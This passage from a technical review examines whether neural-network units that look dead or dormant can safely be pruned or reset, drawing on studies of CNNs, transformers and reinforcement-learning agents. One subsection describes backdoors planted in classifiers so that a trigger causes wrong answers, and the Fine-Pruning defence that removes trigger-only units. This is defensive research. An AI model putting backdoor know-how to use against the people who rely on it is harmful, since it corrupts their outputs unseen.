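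Ranadive and colleagues also trained networks with a strong penalty on selectivity (α = −20) in the first three modules. When the penalty applied from the start of training (epoch 0), accuracy was much lower throughout. When it began at epoch 5, the network did almost as well as one with no penalty. Starting it at epoch 1, 2, 3 or 4 also did little harm, so only the first epoch was critical. The rise in selectivity took only about 2,000 batches of 128 images.

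In the smaller ResNet-18 and ResNet-34, penalizing class selectivity from epoch 0 also did more harm than penalizing it from epoch 5. A weak penalty (α = −1) made little difference to the ResNet-50, regardless of when it began. Rewarding selectivity during the first epochs made the network worse.

The lack of selectivity may not have caused the harm, because such a strong penalty could disrupt early training in other ways. A network that guesses among a thousand classes has a classification loss of about ln 1000 = 6.9. With α = −20, an average selectivity of 0.3 adds 6 to the loss, so at first eliminating selectivity would lower the loss almost as much as learning to classify would. The same penalty did little harm when it began only one epoch later, which partly answers this objection. But by then the network had learned something useful, which may have made it more robust to the penalty.

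The damage was also reversible. When Ranadive and colleagues applied the penalty for only the first four epochs, the network caught up by about epoch 20. When they left it on, the network had not recovered after 60 epochs. An early burst of selectivity seems to help training, but a network without it can still reach normal accuracy once the penalty is removed.

It is unclear why selectivity would help early in training. Ranadive and colleagues found that the outputs of early and late layers were unusually similar in the first epochs. They speculate that the whole network is then close to a linear function, and that the later layers use crude class detectors in the earlier ones. If so, the selective units in the early layers of a trained network are left over from a mechanism it mostly no longer uses, and you might expect them to be less important than the selective units near the output.

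### Are these results evidence about units with low activity?

None of these studies ranked units by firing fraction or mean activation and then removed the least active ones, so applying their results to units with low activity is an inference. Zhou and colleagues mention sparsity and mean activation as measurable properties, but they compared ablation damage only with selectivity, weight size, correlation with the network's predictions, and how well a unit's activity matched a visual concept.

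Amjad and colleagues ranked units by entropy, which comes closest to ranking by activity. However, entropy is low both for a unit that rarely fires and for one that fires on almost every image, so the ranking treats them alike. Their networks also had only ten classes. With ten equally common classes, a unit that fires on every image of one class and on no others has an entropy of 0.47 bits, well above that of a dead unit, so the experiments didn't test the case where a class-selective unit is hardest to tell from a dead one.

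Selective units in these experiments may not have looked inactive. In the ResNet-50, average selectivity in the last module settled at about 0.7. With a thousand classes, a unit with that score has an overall mean activation of about 18 percent of its mean for its top class, so its line on a plot could be well above zero. The bed unit might also have been quite active, since many indoor scenes contain something that looks a little like a bed.

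Setting a unit to zero can change the classifier's output only on images where the unit fires. The drop in overall accuracy therefore cannot exceed the fraction of all images on which the unit fires, and the drop for any class cannot exceed the fraction of that class's images on which it fires.

If a unit fires on 60 percent of the images in one of a thousand equally sized classes and on nothing else, removing it could lower that class's accuracy by up to 60 percentage points. Overall accuracy would fall by at most 0.06 points, even if the network got all those images wrong without the unit. An experimenter who looked only at overall accuracy would conclude that this unit, and every other unit that fires as rarely, was useless.

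## Does a unit that is silent now stay silent later in training and on other data?

A unit that is silent after the early part of training usually stays silent, and in two studies networks lost no measurable accuracy when researchers permanently shut such units off. But many units that are silent in the first steps start to fire later. Even a unit that has been silent for most of training may fire on different data, because it is known to be silent only on the inputs that researchers have tested.

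### A language model without its silent units

Wild and Anderson (2024), in *Uncovering Layer-Dependent Activation Sparsity Patterns in ReLU Transformers*, trained a small transformer language model to predict the next token. The model has six layers of 32,768 ReLU units each. They counted a unit as used in a batch if it fired on at least one of the batch's 8,192 tokens (16 sequences of 512).

After 50,000 of 1 million training steps, Wild and Anderson identified the units that fired on no token in the current batch, about 30 percent of the total. They masked these units, fixing their outputs at zero for the rest of training. Accuracy did not differ statistically from that of runs without the mask. When they masked the same share of units at random, performance collapsed.

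The paper says the mask was in place for the "final 90%" of training, but according to its step counts it was in place for 950,000 of 1 million steps, or 95%. The lower figure may be loose rounding, and either way the mask was in place for nearly the whole run.

The random mask rules out the explanation that the network was so oversized that it could spare any 30 percent of its units. About seven in ten of the randomly chosen units would have been in use. The experiment shows that the network did not need the silent units to become active again, but not how many would have done so, because a masked unit cannot fire.

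One batch is also a small sample of language. A unit that fires on one random token in 10,000 has a 44 percent chance of staying silent for 8,192 tokens. Tokens from the same text tend to share a topic, so a batch covers less than the same number of random tokens would. If a unit responds only to a topic that comes up in one text in 50, there is a 72 percent chance (0.98¹⁶) that none of 16 texts is about that topic. The mask probably removed some such units, if the model had them, and accuracy averaged over all tokens would hardly have changed.

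### Why the first batch is a poor guide

Wild and Anderson don't trust the same test very early in training, because many units that are silent at the start are in use at the end. The table compares the first training batch with a batch at the end of training. Layer 0 is closest to the input. The last column is the third column divided by the second.

| Layer | Silent in the first batch (% of units) | Silent at first, in use at the end (% of units) | Share of the silent units that came into use |
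|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 | 0.05 | 2% |
| 1 | 6.8 | 1.7 | 25% |
| 2 | 9.1 | 2.6 | 29% |
| 3 | 11.0 | 4.3 | 39% |
| 4 | 11.8 | 8.5 | 72% |
| 5 | 12.5 | 12.2 | 98% |

More than half of the model's initially silent units later became active, including nearly all of those in the top layer. A mask based on the first batch would have removed about an eighth of that layer's units. Wild and Anderson suggest that units in higher layers revive more easily because more layers beneath them are changing their inputs. They also say that higher layers may simply benefit from more units.

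A mask made early in training would also have missed most of the units that fell silent later. In layer 0, 84 percent of the units fired in the first batch but not at the end. Few units in the model went silent during the first 8,000 steps, but many did soon afterwards.

Wild and Anderson take this timing as evidence against the usual account, in which an unlucky batch disables a unit. Such accidents should be most common at the highest learning rates, which occurred within the first 8,000 steps. Their runs at other peak learning rates give less clear evidence. As the peak rose from 0.001 to 0.003, the share of units in use at the end fell from 77 to 70 percent, as you would expect if accidents were the cause, but it fell no further at 0.005.

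Units that a network does not use at the end of training may still be useful at the start. In a further experiment, Wild and Anderson trained a new model in which each layer had only as many units as the same layer of an earlier model had used at the end of training. The new model performed substantially worse and left a similar share of its units unused. The lowest layer of the earlier model had used 7,455 of its 32,768 units. In the new model, that layer started with 7,455 units and used only 1,364.

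Their explanation, which they did not test, is that only a certain fraction of random starting weights suits the features a layer learns. On this view, you can remove the silent units after training, but starting with fewer units would have lowered the chance that some had suitable weights.

### How often units revive in a classifier

Leavitt and Morcos write that the activation of a dead unit "will forever remain zero". *Activation Functions in Artificial Neural Networks* describes ReLU nodes that are inactive during much of training, but calls the practical relevance of the problem unclear. Dufort-Labbé and colleagues measured how often dead units revived in a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 and found that the rate depended on the optimiser.

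With Adam, over 99 percent of the units that died never revived. With gradient descent plus momentum, about 75 percent were still dead when training finished. Most revivals came when the training schedule lowered the learning rate, and most of the revived units died again soon afterwards. *Synaptic Stripping* (2023) likewise describes neurons that die early and stay dead for the rest of training. It attributes this to the large jumps that adaptive optimisers such as Adam can cause.

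The ResNet-18 figures can overstate the share of units that stayed dead. Dufort-Labbé and colleagues computed an overlap, the number of units dead both earlier and now divided by the size of the smaller of the two groups. This equals the share that stayed dead only if the earlier group is the smaller one. If 1,000 units were dead earlier and 600 of those are the only ones dead now, the overlap is 100 percent, although 400 units have revived. The number of dead units in this network mostly rose and then levelled off, so the distortion is probably small, but it could matter just after a drop in the learning rate. The runs also used various strengths of a penalty that encourages units to die, and ordinary training might give different rates.

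To test whether revived units mattered, the researchers removed dead units every 1,000 steps, which gave them almost no chance to revive. With both optimisers, these networks ended up about as accurate as networks that kept their dead units, even though revival was much more common with momentum. Units that die and come back therefore seem to contribute little to average accuracy on CIFAR-10.

The masking experiment gave the same result in a very different network. But both results are for average accuracy on data like the training data.

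### Revival or a new sample?

A unit can appear to revive without any change in its weights. *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders* defines a recovery rate for two consecutive stretches of training:

recovery rate = (units silent in the first stretch that fire in the second) / (units silent in the first stretch).

If each stretch were a single batch of 8,192 tokens, the unit that fires on one token in 10,000 would have a 44 percent chance of being silent in the first batch. If it were silent, it would still have a 56 percent chance of firing in the second. A population of such units would therefore have a 56 percent recovery rate even if training had stopped. The paper avoids this problem because its stretches are 10,000 steps long, so a unit this active would practically never count as dead.

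Wild and Anderson compared two different batches, so some of the units that seemed to come into use in the transformer may have been firing rarely from the start. If the first and last versions of the network were run on the same tokens, any unit that changed from silent to firing would have done so because of training.

### Different images for the same classifier

Suppose a unit in the first layer of an image classifier has the pre-activation

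0.4 − average brightness,

with brightness running from 0 to 1. If the training set consists of daytime photographs with a brightness between 0.5 and 0.9, the pre-activation is always between −0.5 and −0.1 and the unit is dead. On a night-time photograph with a brightness of 0.1, the pre-activation is 0.3 and the unit fires, with exactly the same weights.

Firing for the first time on a night-time photograph doesn't make a unit a useful night detector. Its incoming and outgoing weights got no gradient while it was silent, so training never adjusted the signal it sends to the next layer on such images. That signal could as easily hurt the answer as help it. If training continues on night-time photographs, the unit gets a gradient and may become useful. A unit that is silent on the training set is therefore useless to the network as it stands, but it may be spare capacity for a later task.

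*Preserving Plasticity in Continual Learning via Dynamical Isometry* (2026) studies networks that learn from data that keep changing. It calls a unit dead if its pre-activations are negative on the current stream of data, so whether a unit is dead depends on the data. The paper adds a penalty that keeps the weight vectors of a layer roughly perpendicular to one another. Because the penalty acts directly on the weights, when the weights of live units turn as they learn something new, it turns the weights of dead units too. This can revive some dead units, but revival is not guaranteed.

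Norton shows that the data can strongly affect how many units die. He studied game-playing agents whose first layers had fixed random weights, and counted the live units in the next layer. He explains the count by the *offset* of that layer's inputs, the distance from zero to their centre divided by their spread. When the inputs form a tight group far from zero, the boundary between inputs that make a random unit fire and inputs that leave it silent usually misses the group, so the unit fires for every input or for none.

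Pong screens are an extreme case because most of the picture is a bright background that hardly changes. The median offset after the random layers was about 27.5, and 3 to 6 of the next layer's 64 units were alive at the end of training. When Norton subtracted the average screen from every screen, keeping the game and the random layers the same, 59 to 63 units were alive and the agents learned far faster.

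He found the same tendency in image classifiers, where a larger offset left fewer units alive. Changing the offset there also changed the overall size of the inputs, so the offset alone may not explain the effect. Because each network was trained from scratch on altered data, the results show that the data help determine which units die, but not that a particular dead unit will become active again when the data change.

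### Fine-tuning can silence units too

New data can also switch live units off. In *What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?*, Maennel, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues (2020) trained the classifier VGG16 on 20,000 CIFAR-10 images with random labels. They then fine-tuned it (continued its training) on 25,000 other CIFAR-10 images with either real or random labels.

Pre-training sped up the second round of learning in some settings but slowed it in others that used a different scale of starting weights and a different number of random classes. In the later layers, activity could drop abruptly when training switched to the new data and never recover. Maennel and colleagues attribute the slowdown to these layers becoming too specialised for the first set of images, which worsened the problem of inactive ReLUs.

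Random labels force a network to memorise individual images, so its later layers may specialise in an unusual way. A network pre-trained on real labels might lose fewer units. The result is still a reason not to judge a unit for a new task by its activity on the old one, because that activity can rise or fall.

### Rare classes and repeated checks

A unit can fire on some training images and still look dead at every check. This is especially likely in long-tailed datasets, which have a few common classes and many rare ones. Suppose the rarest class has 5 of 12,000 images, and one unit fires only on those five. The unit is alive by the strict definition, but a random sample of 512 images has an 80 percent chance of including none of the five.

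If a training program repeatedly checks for silent units and removes them, it can make this mistake at every check. If each check uses new random images, the unit has less than a 1 percent chance of surviving three checks. Larger samples don't solve the problem if there are enough checks. On ImageNet, a unit that fires on every image of one class and on nothing else has an even chance of surviving five checks of 2,048 images each.

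Dufort-Labbé and colleagues counted dead units on a sample of 512 images and on the full training set, and the two counts matched closely throughout training. They used CIFAR-10, where a sample of that size holds about 51 images of each class, so their result doesn't extend to a class with five images in total. The two counts on CIFAR-10 probably included the same units, because any unit that is silent on the full set is also silent on a sample from it, but matching counts alone don't prove this.

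### Units that respond only to a planted trigger

Backdoors, studied in computer security, provide the clearest case of classifier units that are silent on one kind of data and decisive on another. An attacker plants a backdoor in a network during training so that it gives a wrong answer when its input contains a particular trigger and works normally otherwise.

In *Fine-Pruning*, Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2018) studied backdoors in networks that recognise faces, spoken digits and traffic signs. In the face and speech networks, they confirmed an earlier finding that some units are dormant on clean inputs but respond to inputs containing the backdoor's trigger. As a defence, they tried removing units from the last convolutional layer in order of mean activation on clean inputs, lowest first.

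The removals went through roughly three phases. The first units removed responded to neither clean inputs nor inputs with the trigger, and removing them changed nothing. The next units responded to the trigger but not to clean inputs, and removing them weakened the backdoor while accuracy on clean inputs stayed about the same. In the last phase, the removals reached units that the network uses to classify clean inputs, and accuracy fell.

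The first two phases look identical to someone with only clean data. In both, the defender removes units with low activity and accuracy holds steady, yet the units removed in the second phase controlled the network's answer whenever the trigger was present. The defender wanted to remove those units. But if the rare input had been an unusual but genuine traffic sign, the same procedure could have removed the network's ability to read it, and a test on common signs would not have detected the loss.

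However, low activity on clean inputs is not a reliable sign of a backdoor. Liu and colleagues also showed that the hidden behaviour can depend on the same units as the normal behaviour. When it does, those units are active on clean inputs and the defence fails.

### Rare inputs in language models

The dead neurons that Voita and colleagues found in OPT stayed silent on more than 20 million tokens of text, including encyclopedia articles, forum posts, legal documents, medical abstracts and computer code. Voita and colleagues allow that these neurons may be unable to fire at all, or may respond to patterns too rare to appear in this text.

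If tokens were independent, a neuron would have more than a 5 percent chance of staying silent throughout the sample only if it fired on fewer than about one in 6.7 million tokens. The test is demanding, but it covers only the kinds of text in the collection. A neuron that responds only to a language missing from the collection would look dead however large the sample was.

Two observations fit the second explanation. The dead neurons were all in the first half of the model, and the layers with the most dead neurons were also those where the live ones fired least often. Many live neurons in these layers are extremely specific. The largest model had 5,351 token detectors, which fire almost only on a few particular tokens and on nearly every occurrence of them. One in an early layer detects variants of the word "weather", so it would count as dead in a collection of text that never mentioned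 the weather. Some of the silent neurons could be detectors for still rarer tokens. But a layer whose neurons are mostly far below their firing threshold would also have rare firing and many truly dead neurons, so the pattern doesn't settle the question.

Voita and colleagues found neurons that fire only when a token is within a certain range of positions, whatever the text is about. For example, a neuron that fires only from position 1,500 onwards will be dead on any collection of shorter texts.

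Liu, Wang and Li (2025), in *Emergent Specialization*, identified neurons with an exceptionally strong influence on how well a language model predicts rare tokens. These neurons became specialized only as training went on. Liu (2025), in *No Clustering, No Routing*, found that the language models GPT-2 XL and Pythia need additional influential neurons to predict rare tokens, beyond those that suffice for common ones. These additional neurons are spread through the network rather than clustered.

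The studies support the idea that some neurons in language models mainly handle rare cases, but they don't show that those neurons look dead. They selected neurons for their influence on the model's predictions, not for how seldom they fired, and a neuron that helps predict rare tokens might be active on all sorts of text. GPT-2 and Pythia also use GELU instead of ReLU, so their neurons have no range of inputs where the output is exactly zero.

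*Distributed Specialization* (2025) measured each neuron's influence by ablating it and recording the change in loss on rare tokens. It excluded the most infrequent tokens because they behaved inconsistently across analyses. Its results therefore leave out the tokens for which a neuron that is almost always silent would be most likely to matter.

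## How well do activity scores pick the units that can be pruned or reset?

Activity scores are good at finding completely silent units, and removing those units does little or no harm to the network. The scores are less reliable for units with low but nonzero activity, especially in networks with residual connections or normalisation. A class-selective unit can score almost as low as a dead one, and experiments that compare scores usually measure average performance, which hides the effect of removing such a unit.

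Pruning deletes a unit, usually to make the network smaller or faster. Resetting keeps the unit but gives it new random incoming weights so that it can learn something else. The usual reset also sets the outgoing weights to zero, so that the unit's new random output doesn't disturb the next layer. This has the same immediate effect on the network's output as setting the unit's activation to zero. Resetting a dead unit therefore changes nothing at first, but resetting a class-selective unit removes whatever it contributed to its class.

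### Four scores for one selective unit

A hypothetical unit fires only on images of one class in a thousand. It fires on 60 percent of that class's images, with an average output of 2.0 when it fires. Its mean activation is 1.2 on that class and 0.0012 overall.

*Network Trimming* scores each unit by its *average percentage of zeros*, the share of its outputs that are zero over a set of images. For a unit with one output per image, this is 100 percent minus the firing fraction, or 99.94 percent here. In a feature map, each position counts as a separate output. A map of 64 positions that fires at one position on every image of one class in ten, and is zero everywhere else, scores 99.84 percent. *Network Trimming* assumes that neurons with scores above 90 percent contribute very little, which would include both of these.

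*Mean activation* ranks the selective unit (0.0012) below a unit that outputs 0.002 on every image, even though the constant unit cannot help distinguish any two images.

*Activation times gradient*, which Molchanov et al. derived to estimate how much removing a unit would change the loss, is unaffected by rescaling, but it is an average over images. Suppose removing the selective unit would raise the loss by an estimated 0.1 on each image where it fires. It fires on a fraction 0.0006 of images, so its score is 0.1 × 0.0006 = 0.00006. A unit whose removal would change the loss by 0.001 on every tenth image scores 0.0001 and ranks higher. Molchanov et al. found correlations above 93 percent in ImageNet networks, but they compared the estimates with changes in the average loss, so their result doesn't rule out this problem.

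The *dormancy score* compares a unit with the rest of its layer. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Measure gradients, not activations! Enhancing neuronal activity in deep reinforcement learning*, give the formula that Sokar and colleagues proposed in 2023:

*s*ᵢ = mean of |*h*ᵢ| / [(1/*H*) × Σₖ (mean of |*h*ₖ|)].

Here *h*ᵢ is the output of unit *i*, *H* is the number of units in the layer, and the means are over a set of inputs. A unit is dormant if its score is at or below a threshold τ. In a layer whose units average 0.5, the selective unit scores 0.0012/0.5 = 0.0024. *STAIRS-Former* (Jeon, Cho and Sung, 2026) uses a threshold of 0.05, and Liu and colleagues recommend 0.02 for this score. The unit is dormant at either threshold, although its mean output on its own class is more than twice the layer's average.

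### What the dormancy threshold means for a selective unit

Suppose a unit responds to only one of *C* equally common classes, and its mean for that class is *k* times the layer's average. Its mean over all images is then *k*/*C* times the layer's average, so its dormancy score is *k*/*C*. The unit is dormant if

*k* ≤ τ*C*.

Suppose a unit detects one class perfectly, and let *k* be its mean activation on that class divided by the layer's average. With ten classes and a threshold of 0.05, the unit counts as dormant only if *k* is 0.5 or less. With a thousand classes, it counts as dormant if *k* is 50 or less. Lowering the threshold to 0.02 reduces that limit to 20. A threshold that works well for a small network with few outputs may therefore be far too high for an ImageNet classifier.

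A unit's score also depends on the other units in its layer. If every unit had a mean of 0.0012, each would score 1 and none would be dormant. But one very active unit can make all the others dormant. If 99 units in a layer of 100 have a mean of 0.1 and the other has a mean of 240.1, the layer's average is 2.5 and the 99 units score 0.04 each. If the active unit's mean fell to 0.1, they would score 1 without any change in their own outputs.

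Jeon and colleagues describe dormant neurons as "under-utilized capacity". They trained agents to fight battles in the computer game StarCraft, using a network with a temporal module, which tracks past events, and a spatial module, which relates the fighters to one another. Removing either module increased the share of dormant units, and removing the temporal module increased it more.

The win rates on the same set of battles don't follow this order. Without the temporal module, the win rate fell from 79.0 to 77.5 percent on battles used in training and changed from 57.0 to 57.4 percent on new ones. Without the spatial module, it fell to 71.0 and 54.7 percent. Removing the temporal module produced more dormant units but did less harm, so the share of dormant units was a poor guide to how well the network played. Jeon and colleagues did not prune or reset the dormant units, which would have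 been a more direct test of whether they were useless.

### Pruning units that training has silenced

The best results for pruning by activity come from Dufort-Labbé and colleagues' Demon Pruning, which makes units completely silent before removing them. It penalises the learned scales of the normalisation layers and adds small random changes to the weights of live units. Every 1,000 steps, it removes the units that are silent on a sample of training images.

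Shrinking the scale silences units whose learned offset is negative. With an offset of −0.2 and a scale of 1, a unit fires on every normalised value above 0.2. If the penalty shrinks the scale to 0.04, the value has to exceed 5, so the unit almost never fires. The method doesn't penalise the offset, so that the offset can stay negative. The penalty grows early in training and then fades to give the surviving units time to recover.

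The table shows the results for a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet with Adam, next to those of the most accurate rival method at each pruning level.

| Method | Units removed | Weights removed | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No pruning | 0% | 0% | 75.0% |
| Demon Pruning | 61.8% | 80.1% | 71.5% |
| EarlySNAP | 51.7% | 80.4% | 68.7% |
| Demon Pruning | 74.1% | 89.9% | 66.3% |
| EarlyCroP-S | 66.6% | 90.4% | 64.2% |

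The smaller networks that Demon Pruning produced needed 49 and 34 percent of the original computation to classify an image.

This is good evidence that activity can identify removable units when training has silenced them, but weaker evidence that activity is a better criterion than the alternatives. Dufort-Labbé and colleagues did not add the extra penalty to the rival methods, which choose units using gradients, so the penalty and its schedule might account for the difference. The advantage also depended on the optimiser. With gradient descent plus momentum, Demon Pruning was slightly ahead on the ResNet-50, about level with its rivals on a ResNet-18, and behind them on VGG-16 when it removed a large share of the weights.

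Most of the fall in accuracy from 75.0 to 71.5 percent probably came from the penalty, which silenced units that the network could otherwise have used. Deleting dead units can't have directly caused the fall, but some of it may have come from deleting units that only looked dead, because the method checks just 2,048 ImageNet images. The experiment doesn't test units that fall quiet in ordinary training but still fire on a few images.

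### Resetting dormant units

Dead units reduce the capacity of a network that has to keep learning, and resetting them can make them useful again. Liu and colleagues tested this on a fully connected ReLU network that classified CIFAR-100 images. They added a new class to the training set every 15 epochs, and the network had to recognise all the classes introduced so far. Without resets, its accuracy gradually declined. Resetting the dormant units whenever a class was added improved accuracy and reduced the share of units with very small gradients.

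Most of the other evidence for resetting comes from reinforcement learning, in which agents learn by trial and error and their training data change as their behaviour changes. Liu and colleagues picked 1,000 units that had very small gradients early in the training of an agent with a residual network. None of these units' gradients later rose above the chosen threshold. If units can't recover on their own, that is a good reason to reset them.

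However, a gain from resetting doesn't prove that every reset unit was useless. A reset may destroy a few useful units and still help overall, because many others start learning again. The network can also relearn what it lost. In the CIFAR-100 experiment, the earlier classes stayed in the training set, so the network could replace any lost class-selective unit during the 15 epochs before the next reset. A classifier that you prune after training can't do this unless you train it further.

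Dormancy-based resets helped much less consistently in a more complex network. Liu and colleagues used BRO-net, an agent with residual connections and layer normalisation, to control simulated bodies. The table gives performance relative to the same agent without resets, averaged over three runs, with standard deviations.

| Method | Humanoid stand | Humanoid run | Dog stand | Dog walk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
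| Reset by dormancy score | 1.17 ± 0.07 | 0.96 ± 0.03 | 0.92 ± 0.12 | 0.94 ± 0.06 |
| Reset by gradient score | 1.21 ± 0.03 | 1.16 ± 0.08 | 1.12 ± 0.08 | 1.08 ± 0.04 |
| Shrink and perturb | 1.05 ± 0.12 | 1.08 ± 0.04 | 0.95 ± 0.07 | 1.07 ± 0.02 |

Resetting dormant units helped on one task and seemed to do slight harm on the other three. The harm is uncertain because there were only three runs, but the average over the four tasks was almost exactly 1, meaning no benefit. Shrink and perturb, which shrinks all the weights a little and adds noise, averaged about 1.04. In this network, selecting units by activity apparently worked no better than changing all the weights.

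### Activity compared with gradients

The gradient score in the table has the same form as the dormancy score, but it uses the size of the gradient of the loss with respect to a unit's output instead of the size of the output itself. A unit's score is its average gradient size divided by the layer's average, and units that score at or below a threshold, usually 0.01, are flagged. Liu and colleagues call activity a measure of how strongly a unit expresses itself now, and gradient size a measure of its capacity to learn.

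In one comparison, BRO-net's units were ranked by dormancy score and by gradient on a task in which a simulated dog learns to walk. Resetting units by dormancy score missed many with small gradients and reset many that had large gradients but small outputs. The two measures disagree, but the comparison doesn't show which is right because it defines a good unit by its gradient.

A second comparison avoids that circularity by pruning the units that each score flagged during training on the same task. Removing the units with small gradients reduced performance only minimally, averaged over four runs, while removing those with small outputs did more harm. This is direct evidence that the dormancy score flagged units the agent was using. But Liu and colleagues don't say whether they removed the same number of units for both scores, and removing more units would tend to do more harm. The test also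 covers only one network and one task.

They give three reasons why activity becomes less reliable in complex networks, each supported by an experiment with three runs on the dog-walking task.

Residual connections add the outputs of different branches. Suppose a unit in one branch contributes 0.01 and the connection around it carries 2. Their sum is 2.01, so a measurement taken after the addition makes the unit look active even though it contributes almost nothing. If the unit contributes −2 instead, the sum is 0 and the unit looks dead, although it cancels the whole signal.

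Layer normalisation makes a unit's activity depend on the other units in its layer, because it subtracts the layer's average for the current input and divides by the standard deviation. In a layer with an average of 5 and a standard deviation of 2, a raw value of 3 becomes −1, and ReLU turns it into zero. If the average falls to 1 and the standard deviation stays at 2, the same raw value becomes 1 and the unit fires, even though its own weights haven't changed.

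With activation functions other than ReLU, a unit can output zero and still learn. On a task with a simulated four-legged robot, resetting dormant units worked well with ReLU, but with sigmoid or tanh it sometimes made the agent perform worse than one without resets.

In Liu and colleagues' simpler ReLU network on CIFAR-100, resets based on activity and resets based on gradients brought similar improvements, which fits this explanation. The case against activity scores is therefore strongest for networks with these extra components, a group that includes most modern image classifiers.

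### Would a gradient score spare the selective unit?

Whether a dead ReLU unit has a gradient score of zero depends on where you measure the gradient. Liu and colleagues' formula uses the gradient with respect to the unit's output, which can be large even when the unit is dead, but their proof that a dead unit must score zero uses the gradient with respect to the pre-activation. The proof also applies only when the dormancy score is exactly zero, so it doesn't guarantee that the dormancy and gradient scores agree at a threshold such as 0.02.

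If you measure the gradient at the pre-activation, it is zero on every image where the unit is silent. Suppose all units receive error signals of about the same size, and most units in the layer fire on half the images. The selective unit, which fires on 0.06 percent, then has a gradient score of

0.0006/0.5 = 0.0012.

This is well below the threshold of 0.01, so the gradient score would flag the unit, just as the dormancy score does. If you measure the gradient at the unit's output instead, rare firing doesn't lower the score, so the score would spare the selective unit but might also spare a dead one.

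Rescaling a unit to a smaller output makes it more likely to count as dormant but less likely to count as having a small gradient.

A small gradient can mean that a unit already works well, because error signals are close to zero on images that the network classifies confidently and correctly. Evci's frozen units received little gradient, but removing them hurt the network's performance a lot. A gradient score is therefore a better measure of whether a unit can still learn than of whether a trained network can do without it.

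### Average activity and differences between inputs

*Target-Oriented Pretraining Data Selection via Neuron-Activated Graph* (2026) compared neurons that have high average activity to neurons whose activity changes with the input, using the language model Qwen3-1.7B-Base. It defines a neuron as one column of a weight matrix and measures the neuron's activity as the absolute value of the column's output for an input.

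The experiment switched off one of three groups of neurons. The first had the highest average activity. The second had the largest difference in average activity between 10,000 examples from HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most plausible continuation of a short story, and 10,000 random texts. The third was chosen at random. The paper gives the group size as 25 in one place and 28 in another, about 0.006 percent of the neurons either way. The table shows accuracy on HellaSwag, on the trivia test TriviaQA, and on average over six tests.

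| Neurons switched off | HellaSwag | TriviaQA | Average of six tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.9% | 36.3% | 60.6% |
| Random | 66.9% | 36.2% | 60.5% |
| Highest average activity | 67.0% | 36.2% | 60.3% |
| Largest difference between inputs | 52.9% | 2.0% | 42.8% |

The most active neurons were hardly more important than random ones, but the neurons that responded differently to the two kinds of text were essential. This supports measuring how activity varies across inputs instead of relying on its average.

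The paper doesn't show that quiet specialists are important, though. It doesn't report the average activity of the neurons with the largest differences, and a neuron must be fairly active on at least one kind of text to have a large difference. These neurons weren't specialists for HellaSwag either, since switching them off reduced performance most on TriviaQA.

A larger test in the same paper supports the use of average activity. It ranked the neurons within each layer by average activity, divided each ranking into groups of 50, and switched off the groups of the same rank in all layers at once. The correlation between a group's average activity and the change in loss was 0.71. Switching off the most active group changed the loss 159 times as much as switching off groups in the middle of the ranking. Average activity therefore helped predict the effect of removing large groups, even though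 it failed for the two dozen most active neurons. But the test measured the loss on only 500 samples, so a neuron that matters for a rare topic might have had no visible effect.

### Large weights

Weight size is another score that takes little compute. Chen, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Are the High-Weight Neurons the Important Ones in Image Classification Neural Networks?*, tested it on CIFAR-10 and Mini-ImageNet, which has a hundred classes. They use "neurons" to mean single weights, so setting one to zero removes one connection rather than a whole unit.

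One study compared the largest 10 percent of weights with the 10 percent whose individual removal lowered accuracy most. The two sets had at most about a quarter of their weights in common, compared with the tenth expected by chance. The overlap may be partly noise, because removing one weight from a large network barely changes its accuracy, as the authors acknowledge.

When Chen and colleagues removed the largest 10 percent of weights together from ResNets trained on CIFAR-10, accuracy fell to about chance and did not recover in 20 epochs of retraining. The lasting damage came mainly from removing a narrow band of weights around the largest 0.1 percent. Weight size therefore identifies a few critical connections but is a poor guide to the importance of most others. Zhou and colleagues found that the total size of a unit's incoming weights predicted the damage from removing the whole unit,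 which is consistent with these results.

### Losses that an average hides

None of these comparisons reports results for individual classes. Dufort-Labbé and colleagues report overall accuracy, as do Chen and colleagues. Liu and colleagues report overall accuracy for CIFAR-100 and each agent's performance on whole tasks. The language-model experiment comes closest because it reports each test separately. Switching off the neurons with the largest differences lowered average accuracy by 17.8 points, but the loss ranged from 11.9 points on a story-completion test to 34.3 points on TriviaQA.

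In the ImageNet result from Demon Pruning, removing about 80 percent of the weights lowered overall accuracy by 3.46 points, but some classes could have lost much more. The average drop would be the same whether every class lost about 3.46 points or 46 classes of average accuracy lost all their correct answers and the other 954 lost none. The true pattern is probably between these extremes, but the overall figure isn't enough to determine where.

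Several damaging pruning choices together could still look harmless if judged by overall accuracy. Pruning eight units like the selective one, each important to a different class, could lower accuracy on each of those classes by up to 60 points while lowering overall accuracy by less than half a point.

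## How can one test whether a unit that looks dead is useless?

A unit is useless to a trained network if removing it changes none of the answers you care about. To test this, you can check whether the unit ever fires, look at the inputs that make it fire, and then remove it and count the answers that change. If the unit never fires on the data that matter, you can stop after the first step.

### Start with every training image

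One can run the trained network over the whole training set and record the unit's firing fraction and its largest pre-activation. For a feature map, this is the largest pre-activation at any position. If the largest pre-activation is zero or less, the unit is dead on the training set, and removing it cannot change the network's answer on any training example.

The largest pre-activation also shows how close a dead unit is to firing. Suppose two dead units both have pre-activations with a standard deviation of 1, but one peaks at −0.05 and the other at −6. A slightly unusual image could make the first fire, while the other would need a very different kind of image. Dividing the peak by the standard deviation puts units on a common scale, because rescaling a unit multiplies both by the same factor.

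The network should be in evaluation mode before any measurement. In training mode, dropout sets random outputs to zero, so a unit can look silent on an image that would normally make it fire. Batch normalisation in training mode also makes a unit's pre-activation on one image depend on the other images in the batch. This step is easy to forget. In monitorch's digit example, the validation code never turns on evaluation mode, so the version with dropout measures accuracy with random units off.

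### What a silent sample rules out

If you can only check a sample, the *rule of three* tells you how often the unit might still fire. A unit with firing fraction *f* stays silent on *n* random inputs with probability (1 − *f*)ⁿ. Setting this to 0.05 and solving for *f* gives

*f* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*,

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. If the unit never fires in the sample, you can say with 95 percent confidence that its firing fraction is below 3/*n*.

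| Random inputs, none of which fire the unit | Firing fractions ruled out |
|---|---|
| 256 | above 1.2% |
| 2,048 | above 0.15% |
| 10,000 | above 0.03% |
| 50,000 | above 0.006% |

To rule out a firing fraction of 0.1 percent, you need about 3,000 images.

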